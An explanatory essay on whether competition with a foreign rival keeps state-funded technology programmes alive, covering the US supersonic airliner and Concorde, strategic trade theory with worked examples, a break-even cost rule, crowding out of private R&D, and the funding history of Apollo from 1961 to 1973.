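# Does competition with a foreign rival keep state-funded technology programmes alive? From Apollo and the supersonic airliner to AI

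## What is the competitive-threat argument, and how do states fund large technology programmes?

Governments often defend expensive technology programmes by warning that a rival nation will otherwise develop the technology first. President John F. Kennedy did so on 5 June 1963, when he told the graduating class of the US Air Force Academy that the government would help private companies develop a supersonic airliner "superior to that being built in any other country of the world". Britain and France had agreed the previous November to build a supersonic airliner together, Concorde. The day before the speech, Pan American World Airways (Pan Am), the leading American airline on international routes, announced that it had taken options on six of them. In the JFK Library's text of the speech, *Remarks at Colorado Springs to the Graduating Class* (1963), Kennedy said the spending was spurred by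 "competition from across the Atlantic" and by the productivity of American companies.

Kennedy was blunter in private. News of the order reached the White House less than 24 hours before the speech, according to the Pan Am Historical Foundation's *Juan Trippe, JFK & the Supersonic Transport*, and Kennedy discussed it by telephone with the Treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon. IrishCentral quotes Kennedy complaining in that call about losing "hundreds of millions of dollars in balance of payments", meaning money that would leave the country to pay for foreign aircraft.

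The competitive-threat argument is the claim that a state must fund a technology because a rival nation will otherwise gain a military, economic or prestige advantage. A programme that looks like poor value by ordinary accounting can still win approval if letting the rival have the technology alone would be worse. The argument is therefore useful to supporters of a programme that is hard to justify on its own merits. Horwitch (1982), in *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program*, calls it a "shield" and observes that supporters of the American supersonic transport (SST) could always fall back on the foreign threat when their other arguments failed.

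Whether a claim of competitive threat is true and whether it leads to funding are separate questions. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, American security officials did not think it gave Moscow a decisive strategic advantage, but the United States still put more money into science and education afterwards.

### Danger, markets and prestige

The argument comes in three forms, and advocates tend to use them together. Najeeb Halaby, who ran the Federal Aviation Agency, was the main champion in Washington of an American supersonic airliner. He used all three forms in a memo to Kennedy dated 15 November 1962, two weeks before Britain and France signed their agreement to build Concorde. According to Horwitch, Halaby warned that a successful Concorde would force the United States to "relinquish world civil transport leadership", cause the loss of more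 than 50,000 American jobs, and perhaps leave the country dependent on foreign suppliers for supersonic military aircraft. He added that a future president might conceivably have to fly in a foreign plane.

The military form of the argument is that the rival will become more dangerous, or that the country will depend more on others for its defence. It works best for weapons. Horwitch credits it with protecting the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, from interference and damaging criticism. The argument was weak for an airliner. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, insisted that military grounds could not justify the spending, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*.

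The economic form of the argument is about lost sales, jobs and foreign currency, and the rival can be an ally, as Britain and France were. This argument fails if nobody can sell the product at a profit, because then there is no market to lose. Kennedy accepted this in the speech, saying that if the design phases did not produce an aircraft that travellers could afford and airlines could run profitably, "we shall not go further".

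Claims about prestige can't be checked in the same way, because they are about what other people will think. Halaby wrote in 1963 that without a supersonic airliner the nation would "lose prestige in the eyes of the world". The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode records that the department was unsure and asked its ambassadors. Their answers were mixed, but all of them worried about the country's image. George Kennan, then ambassador to Yugoslavia, objected to the question. He replied that whether Americans could fly to Paris in two hours instead of six was a matter of "supreme unimportance", and that the United States should not treat its competition with the Soviet Union as a sporting contest.

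Kennan's reply suggests that the rival can change depending on whether the argument is about prestige or markets. In the State Department's papers, the threat to prestige came from the Soviet Union, which was developing its own supersonic airliner. The rival for markets was Concorde. Horwitch found that no major American official seriously regarded the Soviet aircraft as a threat to American aviation interests.

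All three forms appear in the American debate about China. *Tech-Politik*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes technology as a matter of military balance, economic strength and displaying national vitality to the world. Much of that contest now concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of building them. Training and running these models requires processing capacity, called compute. The processors are housed in data centres, which supply them with power and cooling.

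### Who decides the money

In the United States, a programme needs two separate acts of Congress. An authorisation creates or continues the programme and permits Congress to fund it, and an appropriation then provides the money (Heniff 2003, *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process*). The Constitution gives Congress the power to appropriate, but the two-step order comes from House and Senate rules. Congress settles about a third of federal spending through its 12 appropriation acts, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*, a guide that quotes the Congressional Budget Office from 1998. Most of the rest goes to benefits and similar commitments, typically under permanent laws. Large technology programmes usually fall within the third that Congress reopens every year.

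A programme's funding depends more on appropriation than on authorisation. Congress can keep funding a programme after its authorisation lapses, and it often authorises money that it never provides. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, is a current example. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which Congress passed partly out of concern for American technological leadership, authorised $17.8 billion for the NSF in fiscal year 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) compares that with the $3.9 billion the White House requested. Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*. That was more than double the request but slightly under half the authorised amount.

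Laws of 2002, 2007 and 2010 also authorised rising budgets for the foundation in response to worries about competitiveness, and appropriations fell short of each. After inflation, its 2025 budget was only $195 million above that of 2003. Fear of falling behind seems to lead more easily to authorisations than to appropriations, as one would expect, since an authorisation takes nothing from anybody else's budget.

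Yearly funding votes also make a long programme vulnerable, even if it is likely to win each one. Suppose a programme needs money for eight years and has a 90% chance of surviving each annual vote. If the votes are independent, its chance of surviving all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Real votes are not independent, because a programme can gain supporters by placing contracts in many states or lose them by overrunning its budget. But one lasting defeat is enough to end it, and opponents can try again each year with a new cost estimate or a new set of legislators. The American supersonic airliner kept its funding through the 1960s under this system, until both houses of Congress voted against further funding in March 1971.

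In Britain the contest takes place earlier and largely out of sight. The cabinet decides which programmes to back, the Treasury controls the spending, and ministers then ask the House of Commons to approve departmental requests known as Estimates. The law requires this approval (UK government, 2011), but it is rarely in doubt. In *Power of the Purse*, written for the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, Fox (2019) compares it to a "rubber stamp". Under a rule that goes back to 1713, only the government may propose spending. Members of Parliament can move to reduce an Estimate that the House has chosen to debate, but not to increase one, and the headings are so broad that a single project is hard to find in them. Fox knows of no modern case in which the Commons missed the deadline for approving the Estimates.

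So serious British reviews normally take place inside the government. For example, the aviation minister, Julian Amery, signed the Concorde agreement with France on 29 November 1962 and told the Commons later that day, according to Hansard (1962), the official record of debates.

The Concorde agreement took effect on signature (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft*, 1963). Article 1, reproduced in Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty*, commits the two governments to share the work, the expenditure and the proceeds of sales equally. In 1973 a minister told the Commons that the treaty "does not contain a break clause" and had no provisions on what would count as a redesign of the aircraft (Hansard, 1973). Rising costs therefore gave neither side an automatic right to leave.

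The Labour government that took office in 1964 inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit and wanted to cancel several prestige projects, including Concorde. According to *A Treaty too Far?*, a history of the Concorde agreement's early years, ministers soon discovered that the agreement was a full international treaty, not a commercial contract. A country that withdrew might face heavy financial penalties, and the argument for continuing was that cancelling would probably cost more than going ahead.

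An exit cost is what a government must pay or lose if it cancels a programme, whether in money, jobs, treaty obligations or standing. It differs from sunk cost, which is money already spent that no later decision can recover. Suppose a government has spent £400 million on a programme, needs another £300 million to finish it, and expects £200 million of benefit from the finished product. Continuing would lose £100 million from today and stopping would lose nothing more, so it should stop. If stopping also meant a £150 million penalty for breaking a treaty, it would lose £50 million more than continuing. The original £400 million affects neither calculation, although it tends to come up in speeches because abandoning a half-built machine looks like waste.

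Under a treaty of this kind, Parliament still has to approve the money each year. But the treaty makes refusal harder and brings in a partner government whose consent nobody at home controls. A programme can therefore continue after the fear that started it has faded.

### Starting a programme and keeping it

The launch of a programme is the decision to start it, and continuation covers all the later decisions to keep funding it. The threat argument has to be judged separately for each, because the circumstances differ so much. At launch, the rival's project is mostly plans and the cost estimates are still low. Kennedy told Congress that the airliner would need no more than a billion dollars over six years, and that the government's share would in no event exceed $750 million. By the time a government is deciding whether to continue, it has seen some of the actual costs, and the rival's machine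 has either flown or run into problems of its own.

The early Cold War provides good evidence about how rivalry helps programmes start. CSIS's historians found that the Soviet threat alone was not enough to build up the National Science Foundation in its first five years, when some in Congress saw its education work as a federal takeover of local schools. The foundation's budget was $3.5 million in 1952. A detailed study of Soviet scientific training in 1955 changed Congress's mind, and it then appropriated $40 million. Sputnik later opened what CSIS calls a "policy window" for proposals that officials had already drafted, including student loans and science grants. Even NASA existed by then in almost all but name. This evidence suggests that a rival's success helps a programme start when someone has a plan ready. It is much weaker evidence about whether rivalry keeps a programme funded years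 later, when its costs have risen sharply.

Showing that rivalry kept a programme going requires a stricter test with two parts. The programme's funding must have survived a serious vote or review after its costs had risen, and there must be evidence that fear of the rival was the reason. A vote or review is serious if the people taking part thought that cancellation could really happen, as in a floor vote in Congress on deleting the money or a cabinet review that considered closure. A routine vote on the British Estimates does not qualify. Concorde survived a serious review in 1964, but if the treaty penalties for withdrawing saved it, rather than fear of the American rival, it fails the second part of the test.

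The second part of the test is much harder, because almost every large programme has several justifications. In his few paragraphs on the airliner, Kennedy appealed to the country's lead in long-range aircraft, commercial success, the future of manned flight and national vigour. The timing of the announcement is also debatable. Time magazine noticed that the passage was missing from the text issued the day before, and thought European competition had obviously triggered it. But a cabinet-level committee under Vice President Lyndon Johnson had already recommended going ahead, and Kennedy told Dillon on 4 June that the announcement was in the next day's speech. Horwitch gives weight to both the recommendation and Pan Am's plans. Concorde probably mattered a good deal to the decision, while Pan Am's order mainly affected its date.

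No single kind of evidence can settle whether a state funded a programme because of a foreign rival, so each kind has to be checked against the others. Votes don't reveal motives, since a senator with an aircraft factory in his home state and a senator who fears French competition will vote the same way. Private records get closer to motive, but the people who wrote them often had a stake in the outcome. Halaby, whose recollections are a main source for Kennedy's wish to beat Charles de Gaulle, the French president, had spent two years lobbying for the airliner. Lawmakers' speeches and memoirs show which reasons they thought would sound best. It also helps to check whether support rose and fell with the rival's fortunes, as it should have if the rival was the reason.

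Horwitch could do this for the American airliner because the files of the aviation agency, a cabinet committee and two presidential libraries were open by 1982. They show that senior officials privately doubted Concorde while the American programme's advocates warned them of the danger it posed. Most comparable papers on the AI decisions of the 2020s are still closed, so researchers must rely on votes, budgets and public statements, where a politician's real reasons are hardest to see.

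## When does a foreign rival give a good reason to spend public money?

A politician can sincerely fear a foreign rival and still be wrong to spend public money in response. Competition justifies a programme only if the rival is building the technology and can succeed, and if coming second would be harmful. Private investors must also be unwilling to pay for the work, the government's programme must change the outcome, and there must be no cheaper response. If any of these conditions is not met, competition does not justify the programme, although the programme may still be worth having for other reasons.

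What counts as success depends on the threat, since an airliner that never makes money can still bring its country prestige.

Coming second does more harm in some industries than in others. Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in his *Testimony to the US Senate Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (2026) that the harm is great wherever a firm must spend heavily before it sells its first chip, drug or aircraft. Each further sale lowers the average cost and helps pay for the next generation, so a firm that loses foreign customers early may never catch up. But he thinks it matters who the rival is. He said it would not be "the end of the world" if Airbus took over commercial jets, because allies leave room for American exports, but he does not expect China to do so.

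A country can catch up with a rival more easily in knowledge than in production. The economist Paul Krugman pointed out in *Is Free Trade Passé?* (1987) that a firm can take apart a foreign product to learn how it works as easily as a domestic one, and only knowledge that spreads by personal contact is likely to stay in one country.

Atkinson's testimony also includes a cheaper response, which is for Western countries to limit sales of airliners made by COMAC, China's state-subsidised manufacturer. He expects that this would give Boeing more money to reinvest and slow COMAC down. It would cost the US Treasury very little, but airlines would have fewer aircraft to choose from.

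### How a subsidy can make a rival withdraw

The economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed in two papers, published in 1983 and 1985, that a government can sometimes make its country richer by subsidising a firm against a foreign competitor. Krugman illustrated this idea, known as strategic trade policy, with a simple example. In his example, Boeing in America and Airbus in Europe can each build a 150-seat aircraft, but the world market has room for only one profitable producer. All the aircraft would be exported, so a country's gain is its firm's profit minus any subsidy.

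The table gives each firm's profit, in arbitrary units. The first two columns of results are Krugman's, and the last is calculated the same way for a second subsidy.

| Who produces | No subsidy | Europe pays Airbus 10 | Both governments pay 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 | Boeing −5, Airbus 5 | Boeing 5, Airbus 5 |
| Only Boeing | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 | Boeing 110, Airbus 0 |
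| Only Airbus | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 | Boeing 0, Airbus 110 | Boeing 0, Airbus 110 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Krugman assumes that Boeing has a head start and commits to production. Without subsidies, Airbus would lose 5 by producing, so it stays out and earns nothing, while Boeing earns 100.

Now suppose that Europe promises, before Boeing commits itself, to pay Airbus 10 if it produces the aircraft. Airbus will then produce whatever Boeing does, because it will earn 5 if Boeing also produces and 110 if Boeing doesn't. Boeing knows this and would lose 5 by producing too, so it stays out. Airbus earns 110, of which European taxpayers supplied 10, so Europe is 100 better off.

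The subsidy works only because it changes Boeing's decision. If Boeing has already committed, the same payment brings Airbus into a market with no room for it. Airbus earns 5, the taxpayers pay 10, and Europe loses 5. A state that starts a programme in answer to a rival risks the same kind of loss, because the rival may already have committed. Kennedy announced the American supersonic airliner six months after Britain and France had signed a treaty, with no break clause, to build theirs.

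The result also reverses if the market is worth less than Krugman assumed. If even a sole producer would lose 20, Boeing would stay out whatever Europe did. A European subsidy of 30 would get the aircraft built and give Airbus a profit of 10, but Europe as a whole would lose 20. The American argument over how many people would pay to fly supersonic was in effect about whether a supersonic airliner would lose money even without a rival.

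If both governments subsidise, both firms go ahead, because each earns 5 even when the other produces too. Each government has then paid 10 for its firm to earn 5. With these numbers, if Europe is certain to keep subsidising, America would do better to let Boeing withdraw, at no further cost, than to match the subsidy.

A foreign rival can give a good reason to spend in a prisoner's dilemma, where each country does better by spending, whether or not the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Spencer and Brander warn in their dictionary entry *strategic trade policy* (2008) that intervention by several governments can create such a dilemma. Krugman thought that European telecommunications equipment was arguably an example. Each country favoured its own manufacturers, and none reached the scale that the whole European market would have allowed.

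Real governments do not know the numbers in the table. Krugman cites work by Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman in which the best policy changes from an export subsidy to an export tax if firms compete on price instead of quantity. Brander (1995), in *Strategic Trade Policy*, accepts that slight differences between models can lead to very different advice. If the market has room for four or five firms, new entrants compete the profits away and the subsidy goes to foreign customers through lower prices. A favoured industry also bids up the cost of engineers and materials for other firms at home. For these reasons, and because he expected interest groups to capture the subsidies, Krugman preferred free trade as a rule of thumb.

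### A break-even rule

A rougher test needs less information about the rival's firms. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, measured the benefit of a counter-terrorism programme by multiplying the probability of a successful attack, the losses it would cause and the share of the risk that the programme removes. The same method suits a technological rival. A programme is worth funding if

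p × L × r + B > C

where p is the chance that the rival succeeds, L is the loss if it does, r is the share of that loss the programme prevents, B is the value of any other benefits and C is the cost.

In an example with invented numbers, a rival has a 30% chance of success, and its success would cost the country $40 billion. A programme costing $5 billion would prevent half of that loss and bring $1 billion in other benefits. The expected loss it prevents is 0.3 × $40 billion × 0.5 = $6 billion, so the total benefit of $7 billion exceeds the cost. The next table changes one term at a time, over ranges that are also invented.

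| Term | Central value | Range | Total benefit across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance the rival succeeds | 30% | 20% to 40% | $5.0bn to $9.0bn |
| L, loss if it does | $40bn | $30bn to $50bn | $5.5bn to $8.5bn |
| r, share of loss prevented | 50% | 10% to 70% | $2.2bn to $9.4bn |
| B, other benefits | $1bn | $0 to $2bn | $6.0bn to $8.0bn |

A 10% change in p, L or r has the same effect on the total, because the three are multiplied together. The answer here is most sensitive to r because r is the least certain, and only r can take the benefit below $5 billion. That uncertainty is realistic, since a government estimating r has to judge both whether its own programme will work and whether having the technology would undo the harm. Halaby's warnings about Concorde were about p and L.

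Mueller and Stewart mainly criticise officials for neglecting probability. They describe a scoring system at the US Department of Homeland Security that gave a possible target up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and added up to 20 for the likelihood of attack, so a target that nobody would ever attack could still qualify for protection. When p is unknown, they work out how high it would have to be to justify the spending. Extra American spending on homeland security had reached $75 billion a year by 2009. They calculated that even if it had cut the risk by 45%, it would have needed to stop 1,667 attacks a year of $100 million each to pay for itself. In the invented example, the programme breaks even when p is 20%, so a minister only has to decide whether the rival's chances are better than one in five.

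The programme can pass this test without being the best choice. A trade restriction that cost $1 billion and prevented 30% of the loss would bring a net gain of $2.6 billion, compared with $2 billion for the programme.

The sum also changes with time, and a rival's success can weaken the case for continuing as much as its failure can. When a government decides whether to continue, C covers only the money still to be spent, less any exit cost that continuing would avoid. If the rival gives up, p falls to zero and only the other benefits can justify the programme. If the rival succeeds, p rises to 100%, but r may collapse because the customers have already signed. With $5 billion still to spend and r down to 5%, the invented programme would bring $3 billion and should stop.

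### Defence, alarm and prestige

Spending to counter a military threat can pass the test even when the threat is very unlikely. If losing a technology race would cost $1 trillion and a $5 billion programme would prevent half the loss, the programme covers its cost if the rival has at least a 1% chance of success. This is a sound reason to insure against some disasters, but the same reasoning lets an advocate justify almost any programme by imagining a large enough loss.

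Advocates of defence research often count its civilian by-products, such as jet engines and the internet, among its benefits. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied 26 industries across the rich countries of the OECD and found that defence research did raise productivity, but modestly. They could separate the effect of the money from how each industry was doing anyway because national defence research budgets rise and fall with wars and changes of government, and affect aerospace far more than textiles. After the attacks of September 2001, American defence research spending rose by about a third in three years, which they estimate added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Some of the benefit also went abroad, where firms in the same industries raised their own research spending.

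Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined major changes since the Second World War in the appropriations of five American agencies that fund research and development (R&D). Increases in civilian research funding raised productivity after eight to 15 years, with estimated returns of 140% to 210%. But they found little evidence of lasting gains from defence research, perhaps because much of it is secret or goes into developing particular products.

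The other difficulty with a military justification is that a programme one government regards as a precaution may look like a threat to its rival, which then speeds up its own work. This security dilemma can reverse the answer in the invented example. Without the programme, the expected loss is 30% of $40 billion, or $12 billion, and the programme halves it to $6 billion. But if the rival tries harder in response and p rises to 50%, the expected loss with the programme is $10 billion. The country has then spent $5 billion to reduce its expected loss by $2 billion and gain $1 billion in other benefits.

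Whether this is a reason for restraint depends on why the rival is building. If it is mainly reacting, an agreement or a smaller programme could leave both sides safer. If it would build anyway, holding back would not change p and would give up the protection. Governments usually have to guess which is true, and the rival has good reason to claim that it is only reacting.

Prestige is also competitive, because one country's gain in standing is partly another's loss. Shawn Kantor, an economist who studied the space race with Alexander Whalley, told Florida State University (2026) that the race's geopolitical benefits were real, but its economic benefits were much narrower than people assume. In *Moonshot* (2025), Kantor and Whalley found that NASA's contractors grew. But Whalley said in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that each dollar spent raised output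 by only about 30 cents, and that the firms grew without becoming much more productive. He thought people should judge a programme like Apollo by how much they value completing the mission.

Nobody can look up the value of prestige, but the break-even rule shows how large it must be to justify a programme. If a programme costs $5 billion and its other benefits are worth $4 billion, prestige must be worth at least $1 billion. In a country of 300 million people, that is a little over $3 per person, which legislators can debate more usefully than national greatness.

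### Does public research displace private research?

The broadest objection to the premise that private money will not fund the work is that public money crowds out, or replaces, private money that would have been spent anyway. Terence Kealey, writing in 2021 for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that American and British plans to raise science budgets to compete with China would fail for this reason. He thinks the best scientists prefer government grants, which let them pursue reputation instead of customers' needs, and that industry, left with weaker researchers, earns less from them and cuts its own spending. He calls the alarm about China a "moral panic" like the one after Sputnik, when the Soviet Union was far too poor to overtake the United States economically.

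Kealey relies mainly on governments' own reviews. In 1991 and 1998 the Congressional Budget Office found that federal R&D had little or no measurable effect on productivity, while private R&D had a large one. In 2003 the OECD reported negative results for public R&D across 21 economies and suggested that it might be crowding out private R&D. Kealey also points to researchers who left the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, after Congress restricted its pure science in 1969. Many went to Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, where they helped invent the personal computer. This fits his theory that public funding displaces private research, but it also fits the theory that private research builds on public funding, since the government had paid for the researchers' earlier work.

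Newer studies mostly contradict him. Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% rise in government-funded R&D led to a further 5% to 6% rise in private R&D in the same industry. Fieldhouse and Mertens, studying the whole American economy, also found that private R&D rose after increases in appropriations, though the rise was small for civilian research and later reversed for defence. *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, which pools 52 studies of firms, rejects crowding out but finds no evidence of substantial extra private spending. *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies* reports that earlier reviews show no additional research, or some crowding out, in about 40% to 45% of estimates. On average, a public dollar seems to buy roughly a dollar's worth of research that would not otherwise have happened, though estimates vary widely.

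A race with a foreign rival may be one of the worse cases for public spending. Moretti and colleagues note that when the supply of specialised engineers is fixed, the state can crowd out private projects by hiring their engineers away. A government in a hurry to beat a rival has little time to train new ones. Kealey does, however, accept federal research for missions that the government needs for geopolitical reasons, such as cybersecurity.

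## Did the race with the Soviet Union keep Apollo funded?

Apollo, which landed American astronauts on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, was a mission of this kind. Kennedy chose it to beat the Soviet Union, and the evidence for his motive is unusually good because he explained it in a memo and in a private meeting that he recorded. It is harder to show that the race kept Apollo funded. NASA, the American space agency, received its largest budget of the period in fiscal year 1965, four years before the first landing, and by 1966 many Americans thought their country had already won.

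### Why Kennedy chose the Moon

Congress created NASA in 1958, the year after Sputnik. Its budget nearly tripled in two years, from $331 million in fiscal 1959 to $964 million in fiscal 1961, according to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. But Sputnik did not lead directly to a programme to land people on the Moon. When Kennedy took office in January 1961, Apollo was an early plan to fly astronauts around the Moon. According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, the agency asked him for more money, and he approved some for a bigger rocket but little for Apollo.

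On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Even then Kennedy put off a decision on a Moon landing because he thought the estimated cost of more than $20 billion was too high, according to *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*. On 20 April, as an American-backed invasion of Cuba was failing at the Bay of Pigs, he asked Vice President Johnson how the country could catch up in space. In his *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), Kennedy listed a space laboratory, a trip around the Moon and a landing with or without a crew, and asked if any other project promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

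Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, saw no chance of the United States being first with a laboratory for several astronauts, because Soviet flights had already shown the ability to launch one. In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, he wrote that a determined effort did give the country a chance of being first to fly people around the Moon. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961), thought it had "an excellent chance" of winning a race to land there. Landing was harder, but American chances were better because neither country yet had the rocket for it.

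Johnson replied on 28 April with *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961), which warned that the Soviets were ahead in "world prestige" and that other countries would side with whichever power they expected to lead. He thought the United States could conceivably land people on the Moon first, by 1966 or 1967, for about $500 million extra in the first year and an average of $1 billion a year over ten years. He also pointed out that the country already led in weather, communications and navigation satellites, which would be useful to other nations and ready much sooner. Kennedy chose the Moon, and on 25 May asked Congress to commit the country to a landing before the end of the decade.

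This competitive threat was unusual because the Soviet Union had already gained the prestige. In the break-even rule, p was therefore 100%, and the open question was r, the share of the lost standing that a landing could win back. That helps explain why Kennedy asked which contest he could win and showed much less interest in which technology would be useful.

He was more explicit on 21 November 1962, when he met James Webb, NASA's administrator, to discuss adding about $400 million to that year's budget. Brainerd Holmes, NASA's head of manned spaceflight, thought the money would bring the first landing forward from October to May 1967. Webb doubted that it would save much time, and he described the landing as one of several priorities, not NASA's top one. According to the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Kennedy told him that the landing had to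 come first and satellites could wait: "This is, whether we like it or not, in a sense a race." Kennedy said that without the Soviet challenge he would spread the research over five or ten years. "I'm not that interested in space," he added, and the only justification for spending so much, so quickly, was the hope of beating the Soviets.

The recording is strong evidence of Kennedy's motive, because he had nobody to impress in that room and was pressing the point against his own administrator. It also shows that he would have paid for some space research anyway, but that the race was his reason for paying for a landing by a fixed date.

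Kennedy also knew roughly what Apollo would cost. Webb reminded him that NASA's first estimate to Congress had been $20 billion to $40 billion, and Dryden warned that practically every NASA programme had grown two- or threefold. Apollo eventually cost $25.8 billion, according to The Planetary Society's *Project Apollo Program Obligations* (2022). But Kennedy did not know whether the Soviets were competing, since there was then no solid evidence that they had a programme to land on the Moon.

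### The doubts of 1963

In January 1963 Kennedy asked Congress for $5.7 billion for NASA, and serious debate about Apollo began. The New York Times argued that nobody had explained or debated the landing enough. Former president Dwight Eisenhower called it "nuts". Some Republicans in Congress suggested a slower programme if national security was not at stake, and Reader's Digest argued that the real danger was Soviet military control of the space just above the Earth.

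American astronauts also faced a gap of more than a year between the last Mercury mission and the first crewed flight of its successor, Gemini. On 18 September Kennedy told Webb that space had "lost a lot of its glamour" and predicted an attack on the budget unless the Russians did something dramatic. Webb spoke of a "driving desire to cut the budget", according to *New tape*, an Associated Press report on the recording (Lindsay, 2011).

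Kennedy responded by telling Webb that they needed to justify Apollo on grounds of national security instead of prestige. He called putting a man on the Moon "a stunt" that was not worth so many billions. But McNamara, who had already rejected the military case for the supersonic airliner, did not think Apollo had substantial military value either. The White House reviewed the question that autumn, and on 30 November senior officials decided not to change the programme's stated aims.

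Two days after his talk with Webb, Kennedy proposed to the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together. He had made a similar offer to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in June 1961, ten days after announcing the goal of a Moon landing. Khrushchev was not interested in 1961 and gave an ambiguous answer in 1963. On 12 November Kennedy ordered Webb to draw up plans for cooperation, but by 19 December, four weeks after Kennedy's assassination, Webb had received no reply from the Soviet Union, according to the JFK Library's *James E. Webb's Career*.

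Historians disagree about what Kennedy wanted. According to NASA's account of the 1962 meeting, he began quietly looking for ways to back out soon after he announced the landing. The space historian John Logsdon, who listened to the whole recording of the September 1963 meeting, disagrees in *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape* (The Space Review, 2011). He points to Kennedy's parting remark to Webb, "We've got to hold this thing", and reads the meeting as a discussion of how to defend Apollo until the 1964 election. The recording supports Logsdon, but the offers to Khrushchev are hard to explain if winning was all that mattered to Kennedy, because a joint landing would have removed the reason he gave Webb for hurrying.

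Congress gave NASA $5.1 billion, 39% more than the year before but about a tenth less than Kennedy had requested. The cut was close to the largest Congress has ever made to a NASA request, which was 11% according to The Planetary Society's *NASA's historical PBR request vs. Congressional appropriation*. Logsdon thinks that Apollo became a memorial to Kennedy after the assassination, and that critics largely left it alone.

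### The budget from 1961 to 1973

The budget figures below are what Congress allowed NASA to commit each year for all its work, not just Apollo. The shares are based on money the government actually paid out, and those from 1962 onwards come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. Fiscal years then began in July of the previous calendar year, so Apollo 11 landed in the first month of fiscal 1970.

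| Fiscal year | NASA budget ($ million) | Change on previous year | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 964 | +84% | 0.8% |
| 1962 | 1,825 | +89% | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 3,673 | +101% | 2.3% |
| 1964 | 5,100 | +39% | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 5,250 | +3% | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 5,175 | −1% | 4.4% |
| 1967 | 4,966 | −4% | 3.4% |
| 1968 | 4,587 | −8% | 2.7% |
| 1969 | 3,991 | −13% | 2.3% |
| 1970 | 3,746 | −6% | 1.9% |
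| 1971 | 3,311 | −12% | 1.6% |
| 1972 | 3,307 | 0% | 1.5% |
| 1973 | 3,406 | +3% | 1.3% |

NASA's budget fell by 35% between 1965 and 1973, or by more than half after inflation. Some of the early fall would have happened anyway, because by the mid-1960s NASA had ordered and built much of the expensive equipment for the landing. A better measure of support is how Johnson and Congress responded to NASA's funding requests.

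For fiscal 1967 NASA asked for $5.58 billion. Johnson, now president, reduced that to $5.01 billion and Congress to $4.97 billion, so the White House made more than nine-tenths of the cut. *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history, attributes the change in mood partly to the successes of Gemini, which had persuaded many Americans that the space race was over. It also points to the government's large commitments in Vietnam and in the Great Society, Johnson's programme of spending on poverty, health and education. Senator William Proxmire tried to cut half a billion dollars from NASA's budget, and then $150 million. NASA's supporters defeated both attempts, but by shrinking margins, according to NASA's *After Apollo, What Next?*.

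The next year was worse. NASA asked for $5.1 billion for fiscal 1968 and Congress cut $517 million. Johnson did not resist, because the federal deficit looked likely to reach $29 billion instead of the $8.1 billion forecast earlier in the year. But figures in *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, another NASA history, show that Congress cut the Moon landing much less than the rest of NASA's work. Apollo made up half of the request but bore only a tenth of the cut, losing $50.5 million, or 2% of its request. Apollo Applications, which was meant to find further uses for the rockets and spacecraft, lost 31%. Space science lost 22%, including an entire programme of planetary probes, and studies of future missions lost all their funding.

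The landing also survived two attempts to delay it. In early 1966 Charles Schultze, Johnson's budget director, advised him to postpone it until the 1970s and cancel the projects that would follow. Johnson refused, but Schultze tried again in August 1967, arguing that NASA might well miss the deadline anyway. He thought it better to drop the deadline at once, citing other spending needs, than to have technical trouble force the decision a year later. Johnson needed savings of about $2.5 billion to get a tax increase for the Vietnam War through Congress. He accepted some cuts to Apollo but kept the deadline.

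These episodes only partly meet the test of a serious review. In an interview for a 1999 radio programme, which appears in The Space Review's *Astronauts, guns, and butter*, Schultze said that when he proposed cuts, the landing itself was already "in concrete" and the date was "in soft concrete", so officials were arguing about the pace, not cancellation. He proposed taking a couple of hundred million dollars out of a programme costing between $3 billion and $4 billion a year.

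There is also little evidence that fear of the Soviet Union protected the date. Johnson once said that Americans would not accept "going to bed each night by the light of a Communist moon", and a private analyst predicted in 1966 that competition with the Soviets would help keep NASA's programmes alive. But when Schultze explained Johnson's support 30 years later, he mentioned that many space facilities were in Johnson's home state of Texas and did not mention the Soviet Union. After so long, that omission is only weak evidence.

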